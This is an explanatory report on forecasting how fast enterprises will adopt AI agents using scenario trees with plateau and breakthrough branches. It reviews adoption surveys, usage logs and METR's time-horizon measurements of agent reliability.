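# Forecasting How Fast Enterprises Will Adopt AI Agents: Scenario Trees with Plateau and Breakthrough Branches

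## What is being forecast, and what a scenario tree is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using software tools or a robot body, without a person directing each step. Forecasting enterprise adoption means estimating how many companies will use agents by a given date and how much of their work they will hand over. Both depend heavily on how good agents become, and experts disagree widely about that.

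A company making plans in late 2026 can buy a few agents for narrow jobs and leave its organisation unchanged, or it can rebuild ordering, accounts and customer service around them, which takes years and is expensive to undo. The better choice depends on what agents will be able to do around 2030. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), gives a plausible range for 2030, from a plateau near the level of late 2025 to systems that broadly surpass people. The experts consulted for the paper had little confidence in their own ability to predict the pace of progress.

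The evidence behind that range stops in October 2025, and the bottom of the range has risen since then. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimated in December 2025 that one leading model could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours (cited in Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American policy institute RAND). *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026), a study for British policymakers, reports that METR's estimate for the leading models had reached twelve hours by February 2026. A plateau that began today would therefore be higher than the one the OECD paper describes.

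The Government Office for Science also describes a shift since 2023 from passive chatbots to agents that plan and carry out longer tasks with little human intervention. A chatbot given an unpaid invoice can draft a reminder, but a clerk still has to look up the customer, send the letter and note the date. An agent with access to the ledger and the mail system could find every overdue account, check whether the customer had disputed the bill, send the reminder, record it, and return any cases it could not settle to the clerk. The same underlying model may drive both, but the company has given the agent permission to act. This creates a new risk, because an agent's mistake can reach the customer before an employee has a chance to catch it.

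### Forecast, distribution, scenario, tree

Suppose we want to forecast what share of large companies will have agents doing a substantial part of their routine office work at the end of 2030. There are four ways to answer this question, and the numbers in the answers below are all illustrative.

A point forecast is a single figure, such as 50%. A probability distribution assigns a chance to each possible answer, such as an even chance of 20% or 80%. A scenario is an internally consistent account of one way the future could go, with or without a probability. In one scenario, agents stop improving in 2027, most firms keep them for drafting and look-ups under close review, software suppliers compete on packaging, and by 2030 only one large company in five has gone further.

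A scenario tree is a set of scenarios arranged as a series of forks. Each branch is one possible answer at a fork and has a probability conditional on the branches before it. A complete path from the trunk to a tip is one scenario. In a very small tree for how fast enterprises will adopt AI agents, the first fork is whether agents' abilities keep improving through 2028 (two chances in three) or stall (one in three). If they keep improving, the next fork is whether companies let agents act without approval for each step (three in four) or hold back, perhaps because of insurers, regulators or their own staff (one in four).

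| Path | Probability | Share of large companies, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability stalls | 1/3 | 20% |
| Ability improves, companies hold back | 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 | 20% |
| Ability improves, companies hand work over | 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 | 80% |

*All figures illustrative.*

The paths add up to the same distribution as before, an even chance of 20% or 80% adoption. But the tree separates two causes of low adoption that the distribution combines. If agents' abilities have stalled, competitors can't get much more out of them either, whereas if companies are merely hesitant, a rival that stops hesitating can gain an advantage. The tree is also easier to revise. If agents are still improving in 2028, the chance of 80% adoption rises from one half to three quarters, and forecasters don't have to rethink the rest of the tree.

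Writers on the subject use the word "scenario" loosely, and Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, traces scholars' complaints about the confusion back to 1991. The Government Office for Science deliberately lets its scenarios overlap, since the real future may mix elements of several or pass from one into another. In a scenario tree, however, exactly one branch at each fork has to happen, or the probabilities will not add up to one. A forecaster therefore has to turn published scenarios into questions with mutually exclusive answers before placing them on a tree and assigning probabilities.

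The point forecast of 50% is the mean of the distribution (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80%), so it is off by thirty points in either case. This error can matter because a company's gains often don't rise in a straight line with adoption, so the gain at average adoption can differ from the average gain. For example, a wholesaler might consider a $10 million rebuild of its ordering system so that its customers' agents can buy from it directly. The rebuild earns $25 million if more than 60% of customers use agents, and nothing otherwise. At the forecast of 50%, the wholesaler expects to lose $10 million and turns the project down. But across the two cases, the rebuild earns an average of $12.5 million, which is $2.5 million more than it costs. Relying on the single figure therefore leads to the wrong decision, and it also hides the option of waiting to see whether agents keep improving.

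Outcomes can cluster at two ends like this when adoption depends on thresholds. A capability gate is a measurable threshold of ability that AI systems must pass before a given kind of adoption becomes practical. If an agent that closes the monthly accounts makes an error one month in five, an accountant has to redo the work every month and the saving disappears. At some higher level of reliability the agent saves money, and many firms discover this at about the same time. But capability gates probably differ between kinds of work, which would produce several clusters, or a single broad one, instead of two. The OECD range describes ability, so it doesn't show that adoption will split in two. The two-cluster case is a reason to distrust averages, but it isn't a finding about 2030.

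### Two traditions: stories and arithmetic

Scenario planning grew out of the study of nuclear war. According to strategy+business, Herman Kahn, then a young defence analyst at RAND, began telling brief stories in the late 1940s about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2009) dates the planning method to the 1950s. It compares Kahn's scenarios, which were hypothetical sequences of events, to plot synopses, and describes how he used them to convince the US Air Force that different sequences could lead to very different outcomes. Kahn wanted his scenarios to be plausible, but the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, a chapter from his 1967 book with Anthony Wiener, warns planners against considering only the most probable or conventional cases, because history regularly produces sequences that most observers would have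 rejected in advance. The same warning applies to dropping the extreme branches of an AI forecast because they sound odd.

From 1967, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell drew on the expertise of Kahn's Hudson Institute, according to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*. Until then, Shell had planned from forecasts. The economist Pierre Wack, who developed Shell's scenario method with Edward Newland, argues in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. They assume that tomorrow will resemble today, and they fail at large shifts, when a company needs them most. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was for the American economy to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

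Wack's own early attempt at an alternative did not work either. At Shell's French company, he combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market, into four scenarios, but they led only to obvious and conflicting advice. He learned from the failure to separate what is uncertain from what is already on its way. For example, after heavy rain falls on the upper Ganges, we know without a scenario that high water will reach the towns downstream within days. The equivalent for agents might be a three-year software contract signed this autumn, which binds a firm until 2029 whatever happens to the models.

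The story that Shell foresaw the 1973 oil crisis is weaker evidence for scenario planning than its popularity suggests. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based partly on Shell's scenario archives, treats the story as partly a myth that Wack and his followers spread, and argues that Shell also used scenarios to present a favourable future for oil to governments and the public. A 2013 Harvard Business Review article argues that scenario planning at Shell was never really about prediction.

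Decision trees developed separately, in business schools and consulting. *Decision Trees for Decision-Making* (Magee, 1964) describes a fictitious chemical company that must choose between building a big plant for $3 million and a small one for $1.3 million, which it could expand after two years for another $2.2 million. Its managers estimate a 60% chance that demand starts high and stays high, a 10% chance that it starts high and then falls, and a 30% chance that it is low throughout. The chance of a high start is therefore 70%, and the chance that demand stays high, given a high start, is 60 ÷ 70, or about 86%. This 86% is a conditional probability, and every branch of a scenario tree has one.

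Magee then works backwards from the later decision to the earlier one, a procedure he calls rollback. If demand starts high, expanding the small plant is worth about $2.67 million on average, $160,000 more than not expanding. He therefore assumes the company would expand, and uses that value to calculate what the small plant is worth at the first decision. On average, the big plant is worth $3.6 million and the small one $2.4 million.

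A forecast of agents in 2030 has to take its probabilities from expert judgement, because nobody can count past cases. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls that many statisticians of the 1950s would accept only probabilities based on observed frequencies. At Harvard Business School, he and Robert Schlaifer instead asked managers and engineers for their judgement, and Raiffa drew the problems as trees because many of his students were bright but had little mathematics. The experts cooperated but were overconfident. Ranges that should have captured half of the true values captured about a third. We should expect the same overconfidence in forecasts of agents.

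A scenario tree takes its content from Kahn and Wack and its arithmetic from Magee and Raiffa. Unlike a decision tree, it contains only events outside the company's control. The company's own choices come in afterwards, when it compares its plans across the finished branches. Not everyone accepts combining scenarios with probabilities, and neither Hobbs and colleagues nor the Government Office for Science attaches probabilities to its scenarios.

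### What AI can do, what firms use, what firms gain

A forecast that "agents will transform business by 2030" combines three claims, each of which can be true without the next. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish when a capability first exists, when people build it into widely used products and workflows, and when it measurably affects productivity or jobs. They point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different things. RAND discloses that language models drafted most of the report's text under human direction and checking, so the report is best read as a synthesis of other people's work.

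The gaps between the stages can be long. Sarma and colleagues note that in American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its initial adoption. They contrast this with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which reached 100 million users within two months. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to AI, because opening an account in a browser doesn't require any reorganisation. The slow part of electrification was rebuilding the factory, and a company that hands a process to agents also has to reorganise some of its work.

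Adoption can also continue after AI stops improving. In the OECD paper's scenario where progress stalls, companies keep spreading existing systems and building applications on them. The Government Office for Science has two scenarios in which progress slows, one with limited adoption and the other with significant adoption. In its 2026 revision, the office also made the effect on jobs a separate factor from adoption, to avoid confusing how widely firms use AI with how that use changes work. Profit should be kept separate too, because a firm can run agents in every department and earn no more than before. The tree therefore forecasts use, and its early forks represent different paths for AI ability. Gains are included when a company assigns a value to the outcome at the end of each branch.

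### The parts of the tree

To build the tree, a forecaster first defines the outcome at its tips by specifying which companies count, what counts as use, and the deadline. Without that definition, two forecasters can agree on every fork and still give different answers. The forecaster then adds the capability gates. The three that matter most for agents are completing long tasks reliably, continual learning (the ability to gain lasting knowledge and skill from use after deployment), and robotics for manual work.

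The forecaster then identifies the critical uncertainties, which are the unknown factors that matter greatly to the outcome, and reduces them to a few scenarios. The plateau and breakthrough branches are the two extremes. On the plateau branch, the abilities of the best AI systems stop improving, or nearly stop, at a stated level and date. On the breakthrough branch, progress speeds up until AI matches or surpasses people at most cognitive work. Each branch needs a curve over time and a plausible cause for that curve.

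The forecaster then links ability to adoption, allowing for delay and for an adoption ceiling, the share of firms at which adoption levels off. Assigning probabilities comes after this, because nobody can sensibly judge the chance of an undefined branch. The last step is to do the calculation and name signposts in advance. These are observable events that are more likely on one branch than on another, and the company can use them to revise the tree as the years pass.

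## How many enterprises use agents, and what counts as use

In 2026, 89%, 40% or 15% of large companies use AI agents, depending on what counts as use.

The 89% comes from a November study of large American firms, PYMNTS's *51% of Executives Say Internal Barriers Hold AI Back More Than Technology*. In it, 78% of firms would limit agents to reading company directories, and only 20% would let them complete tasks with approval or act on their own. An agent that is only allowed to look things up is close to a search tool. The summary gives neither the question wording nor the number of respondents. PYMNTS (2026), a trade publisher, surveyed 60 technology executives for a related August report. In a sample that size, a figure of 20% has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

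The 40% comes from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June. McKinsey asked how far each organisation was using agents in each of eleven business functions, such as IT or human resources. It defined agents as systems built on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among the 595 respondents at organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% said they were at least scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27% in 2025. Another third were piloting or experimenting, and 27% reported no use. At smaller organisations, the scaling share stayed at 22%.

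The 40% figure refers to each firm's most advanced function. Across organisations of all sizes, no more than 12% of respondents were scaling agents in any single function.

The 15% comes from Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), a survey of 501 American senior managers and executives conducted between April and June. It included only firms that were already at least piloting agents. Of the respondents' organisations, 42% were testing agents or had made a first deployment, 43% had deployed them in more than one function, and 15% had several agents working together across functions at scale. In McKinsey's data, somewhat more than half of large organisations were at least piloting agents, and 15% of that group would be 8% or 9% of all large firms. This conversion is rough because the two samples cover different countries and company sizes.

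The US Census Bureau asks employers of every size whether they have used any kind of AI in the past two weeks. About 18% said yes at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). The share was 19.8% in the period ending 3 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Because the question also covers chatbots and image recognition, the share using agents must be lower.

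### A ladder of adoption

These figures become comparable once we arrange them by how much a company has handed over. The agent that chases unpaid invoices can illustrate the five rungs:

1. Trial. The accounts department tests the agent on last month's invoices, and no regular work depends on it.
2. One function in production. The agent drafts this month's reminders, and a clerk approves each one.
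3. Scaled across functions. Sales, purchasing and human resources run agents of their own as a matter of routine.
4. Acting without approval of each step. The agent sends the reminders itself, and the clerk sees only the disputed bills.
5. A core process redesigned around agents. The company drops its monthly collection round, and agents follow every account from order to payment, with new jobs for the people who supervise them.

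The first three rungs measure how widely a firm uses agents, while the fourth measures how much freedom it gives them, so a firm can reach the fourth rung in one department without reaching the third. A firm can also drop to a lower rung by cancelling a project.

Three more surveys add data on the higher levels of use. In a survey by the outsourcing company Genpact, 79% of respondents had agents in production, 20% used them broadly and consistently across functions, and 9% had finished transforming their operating model, according to EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026). The trade outlet Sostav reports that Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an IT services company, surveyed more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries and found that only 10% of their organisations let agents make decisions in several functions without human approval. In EY's *Organizations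 with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions, but only 21% let them initiate financial transactions.

| Rung | Source | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the ladder: any AI | Digital Watch (Census data) | US employers of all sizes | 19.8% in May |
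| Trial or higher | PYMNTS | Large US firms | 89% |
| Trial or higher | Tinkoff and colleagues (McKinsey) | Organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | 73% |
| One function in production | EconoTimes (Genpact) | Genpact's respondents | 79% |
| One function, at scale | Tinkoff and colleagues (McKinsey) | Organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | 40% |
| Scaled across functions | EconoTimes (Genpact) | Genpact's respondents | 20% |
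| Scaled across functions, agents coordinated | Deloitte | US firms already piloting agents | 15% |
| Without approval, any material decision | EY | Business and government leaders | 41% |
| Without approval, several functions | Sostav (TCS) | Executives in 25 countries | 10% |
| Core process redesigned | EconoTimes (Genpact) | Genpact's respondents | 9% |

EY's figure fits its rung only loosely, because a person may still have to approve a decision that an agent makes. The 20% in the PYMNTS study has no row of its own because it combines firms that would require approval with firms that would not. The top rung is also the hardest to measure. Tinkoff and colleagues report that about a quarter of ordinary respondents, and nearly three-quarters of the 6% who profit most from AI, have fundamentally redesigned workflows because of it. Those answers could refer to a single workflow and any kind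 of AI, which may be why the figures are so much higher than Genpact's 9%.

### Are companies giving agents more freedom?

The technology news site VentureBeat has asked in several survey waves whether organisations let AI agents change live software based on automated tests alone, with no human review. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents either allowed this for some changes or were building towards it within a year. By August the share was 56%, as Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. Only 32% already allowed it in August, and the rest of the 56% were building towards it. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

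VentureBeat questioned different people each month, so a change in the sample could have produced the fall. One known difference is that executives with the final say on AI purchases rose from 44% of respondents in July to 53% in August. That doesn't explain the fall, because these executives were keener than the rest in July, at 88%. If each group's views had stayed the same, the executives' larger share would have raised the total by about two points. Instead the total fell by nineteen points, and the figure for these executives fell from 88% to 61%.

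Chance is a weaker explanation too. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026) reports that August's survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents, and July's had 108 in all. In random samples of that size, a swing of 12 or 13 points would be unremarkable, but one of 19 would be rare. However, the respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, not random samples, and August's survey may have attracted more people from cautious industries. July's share may also have been unusually high, since VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reported a share of two-thirds in an earlier wave of 157 enterprises.

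The PYMNTS figures support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. In November 2025, nearly 40% of product leaders were open to giving agents active permissions, according to PYMNTS (2026), compared with the 20% of firms a year later. The first figure comes from 60 chief product officers, according to PYMNTS's *Enterprises Rapidly Adopt Agentic AI After Months of Caution*, while the respondents behind the second may have held other jobs. The safest reading is that some companies became more cautious in 2026, by an unknown amount. A forecaster should therefore give real weight to the branch on which agents improve but companies still hold back.

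### Why the surveys disagree

Companies that sell agents, or advice about them, paid for most of these surveys. They can influence the results without falsifying anything, by choosing whom and what to ask. CrewAI, which sells software for building agents, surveyed 500 senior executives and reported that 65% of their organisations already used agents, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). All 500 planned to expand their use that year, which suggests that CrewAI reached few sceptics. *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* (Millares, 2026) reports that the cloud consultancy Caylent found 98% of enterprise leaders would let agents change live systems given the right safeguards. Including that condition in the question makes it hard to say no. A sponsor can also benefit from low numbers. Deloitte, which sells help with preparing processes for agents, found that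 only 5% of organisations had processes that were highly prepared.

Survey results also depend on who answers. At least 1,000 of McKinsey's 1,719 respondents were executives or senior managers, and each one answered for a whole organisation. An executive may know the budget for an agent project without knowing whether anyone in the warehouse uses it. Allen adds that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as proof of efficiency. Respondents' enthusiasm for AI also differs between samples. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents report regular use of AI in at least one function, whereas the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a figure of 37% for American firms with at least 250 employees. McKinsey's organisations are often larger than that, but size alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

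The adoption rate also depends on whether one counts firms or the people who work in them. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, and they employ about 27% of the workforce. The 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employees account for 56%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in a Census supplement covering November 2025 to January 2026, but that the figure rose to 32% when each firm was weighted by its number of employees. An Atlanta Fed survey of executives in November 2025 gave an employment-weighted figure of 78%. Allen considers differences in samples and units of analysis the most important reason for such gaps. But weighting the Census data closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%, so wording and the choice of respondents probably matter more than he suggests.

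The Census Bureau's survey shows most clearly how wording affects measured adoption. Until the autumn of 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it changed this to "in any of its business functions", and measured adoption jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). A growth curve fitted across that change would include the effect of the new wording as growth in adoption. The European survey asks about each of eight AI technologies and excludes firms with fewer than ten employees. Its 2025 figure was 20.0%, according to *The Agentic Economy* (2026), but because the surveys differ, this doesn't show that European firms were ahead of American ones.

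### Usage logs and field studies

Usage logs avoid these problems of self-report. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models, records whether a model ends its turn by calling an external tool, for instance to query a database or run code. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) counts the tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in such responses. These agentic tokens made up 0.3% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025, 8.5% in September 2025 and 76.8% in September 2026. Total traffic grew about 200-fold over those twenty months.

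This is strong evidence that agents do far more work than they did, but it is a poor guide to how many companies use them. OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's tokens, and a few heavy users could account for much of the growth. Agent requests also use far more tokens than most. In a sample from June to October 2026, an average agent request used about 48,000 tokens and a coding request 61,000, against 9,500 for everything else. Agent and coding tasks took two-thirds of the tokens, which implies that they made up only about a quarter of requests. A tool call may also be just a look-up, so the measure cannot separate the second rung of the ladder from the fourth.

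*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and paid contractors, analysed logs from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organisations. Output grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among firms that had joined by the start of that period, but the overwhelming majority of it came from ordinary, non-agentic use. On OpenRouter, half of all tokens were agentic in March 2026. The two sources cover different customers. OpenRouter's traffic includes software that calls models directly, while the ChatGPT study covers office workers in a company workspace and leaves out any agents their employers had connected to OpenAI's models in other ways.

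OpenAI's workforce shows how quickly a company can move from chat to agents. In January 2026, its engineers already did more than half of their AI use through Codex, its coding agent, while legal and recruiting staff rarely used it. By April, Codex was dominant across functions, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026). OpenAI had encouraged the change by running training sessions and regularly collecting feedback. Few companies have as much expertise or as strong a motive, so four months is better treated as a lower limit on the time a company needs than as typical.

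The best evidence on how much freedom agents have in practice is a field study, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agent systems in production or pilot use. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to judge the results. Builders limited the agents' autonomy deliberately because reliability was their biggest problem. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks and events for agent developers, so the systems they studied were probably better than average. Models have improved since, and agents may now take more steps before a person intervenes. Still, the results fit the TCS figure of 10% better than Caylent's claim that 59.5% of organisations already run agents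 autonomously.

### A question that can be settled

The question in the earlier worked example was how many large companies will have agents doing a substantial part of their routine office work. Nobody publishes that number, so the question has no agreed answer even for today. A usable outcome must be based on a figure that someone will publish again in 2030.

Ideally the measure would sit on the fourth rung, where the larger savings and risks begin. But EY's survey is the first of its kind, and VentureBeat's samples are small and self-selected. The Census Bureau has by far the best sample, with about 20,000 responses per round, but its regular question isn't specifically about agents. McKinsey's figure is the best compromise. McKinsey has published it for two years running, and a sample of 595 gives a margin of error of about four points, ignoring the weighting. McKinsey also checked the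 552 people who answered in both years and found the same pattern as in the full sample, which makes it less likely that new respondents produced the rise from 27% to 40%.

The outcome at the tips of the tree is therefore the answer to this question:

*In the McKinsey Global Survey on the state of AI with fieldwork in 2030, what percentage of respondents at organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more will report that their organisation is at least scaling AI agents in one or more business functions?*

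The population is organisations of that size worldwide, as McKinsey samples them. The threshold for each organisation is "at least scaling", so pilots and experiments don't count. The source is McKinsey's published report, with its usual weighting by national GDP and with organisations that use no AI included in the total. A yes-or-no version also needs a cut-off, such as 70% (illustrative). Forecasters should agree on the following rules before they assign any probabilities:

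- The 2026 report also gives a share for agents scaled across the whole organisation (about two in ten) and one for coding agents at large enterprises (31%). Neither settles the question. Coding agents do count towards the total wherever they meet McKinsey's 2026 definition of an agent.
- If McKinsey changes the wording and publishes results for both versions, the old wording decides. If it publishes only the new version, an independent judge, named in advance, decides whether an organisation could count under one wording and not under the other. If so, the 2029 figure stands in.
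- If McKinsey runs no survey in 2030, or has not published the figure by 30 June 2031, the 2029 figure also stands in. If that is missing or uses different wording too, the question is void.
- The first published figure is final, even if McKinsey revises it later. Where the text and a chart disagree, the chart decides.

The forecast covers McKinsey's respondents, who are keener on AI than companies in general. A company that uses it for planning should expect the share among all companies to be lower, and should make its own assumption about how many of the companies using agents let them act without approval.

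## Completing long tasks reliably

Before a company lets an agent act without approving each step, it needs to know how often the agent will get a whole job right. Longer jobs are harder to get right because there are more chances to go wrong and an early mistake can spoil the work that follows. The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

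### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the result of each one. To measure how long the tasks take people, METR pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to attempt them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. Each agent gets six attempts at every task.

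METR then fits a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, write out this logistic model, which is equivalent to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where p is 0.8, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Because the curve depends on the logarithm of task length, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.

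A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so for an agent that chases 1,000 unpaid invoices a month, the relevant length is that of a single case. The people METR times come to each task without background, like a new hire, so an employee who already knows the work would usually finish sooner.

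### The values so far

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Three months later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes, but with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to Zeroshot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*. The interval was wide partly because METR had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more.

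In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 of at least eight hours. The intervals around its estimates narrowed, although METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. The change also raised the estimates for GPT-5, to 3 hours 34 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, to 5 hours 20 minutes, though neither model had changed.

In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

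The longest time horizon on METR's tracker in August 2026 was at least 16 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In February, METR (2026) had already described the enlarged task collection as nearly saturated. When an agent passes almost every task, the test can only set a lower bound on its horizon.

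*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. Much of a manager's work is more like designing a test than passing one, and when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

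### How fast horizons grow, and how firm the numbers are

METR's 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR estimated that it had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

These growth rates are more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. A capability gate depends on the horizon an agent has reached, so it is subject to this larger uncertainty.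 ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time.

Ge and colleagues dispute that the growth is exponential. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's values up to November 2025 and found that it had passed its steepest point in June 2025. On such a curve, the level at the steepest point is half the ceiling. The leading models had horizons of about an hour and a half to two hours that summer, so the ceiling would have been three or four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about three times that ceiling in February 2026, so the slowdown they had found didn't happen. They offered their curve as a rival hypothesis, not a forecast, and they were right that early data can fit several curves.

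Doubling the time a task takes people may not always add the same difficulty for AI either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost steidily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An agent that has mastered a company's half-hour tasks may not be about to master its half-day ones.

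### Why small errors add up

In March 2025, agents often had the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Small error rates can produce this pattern because they compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any error ruins the task, it completes a ten-step task 90% of the time but a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99^100). To complete the 100-step task 80% of the time, it needs to get each step right 99.78% of the time, and to complete it 99% of the time, it needs to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

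Real agents can notice and fix their errors. If the agent in the example fixed four out of five of its errors, its effective error rate would fall from 1% to 0.2% a step, and it would complete 100 steps 82% of the time instead of 37%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

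Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed in 2025 that agents fail at a roughly constant rate for each minute a task would take a person. Every agent would then have a half-life. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

If the failure rate is constant, as Ord proposes, an agent's chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h), where h is its 50% horizon. Setting this to 0.8 gives t/h = log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5 = 0.32, so the agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. The table compares this prediction with METR's estimates on the older set of tasks. The figures for GPT-5 and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, come from a post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

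| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | any | any | 0.32 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

All three ratios are too low, and the newest model has the lowest. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon grew by about a third. The individual ratios are uncertain, partly because all three 80% horizons fall in the range where Fithian found that task length is a weak predictor of difficulty. There, a small change in an agent's success rate can change its 80% horizon substantially.

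The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon falls below 0.32 if some tasks suit the agent much better than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 40 hours on familiar tasks and 20 minutes on unfamiliar ones, and the test contains equal numbers of each (illustrative figures). Its 50% horizon is then about 102 minutes and its 80% horizon about 14.5 minutes, a ratio of 0.14, even though it fails at a constant rate on each kind of task. The ratio also falls if most failures come early, for example because the agent misreads its instructions, and an agent that gets through the first few minutes usually finishes. A general ability to recover from errors can't explain the low ratios, because it lowers the failure rate, which lengthens both horizons by the same factor and leaves the ratio at 0.32.

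METR's data on GPT-5 suggest that success depended heavily on the task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have succeeded six times out of six on only about one task in 64. Ord's model may still describe how an agent fails at one kind of task, but it fits a varied collection of tasks poorly.

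An agent with a 50% success rate may be dependable on some jobs and useless on others. A company can choose which jobs to hand over, but it first has to find out which ones the agent does dependably, and it can't work that out from the published average.

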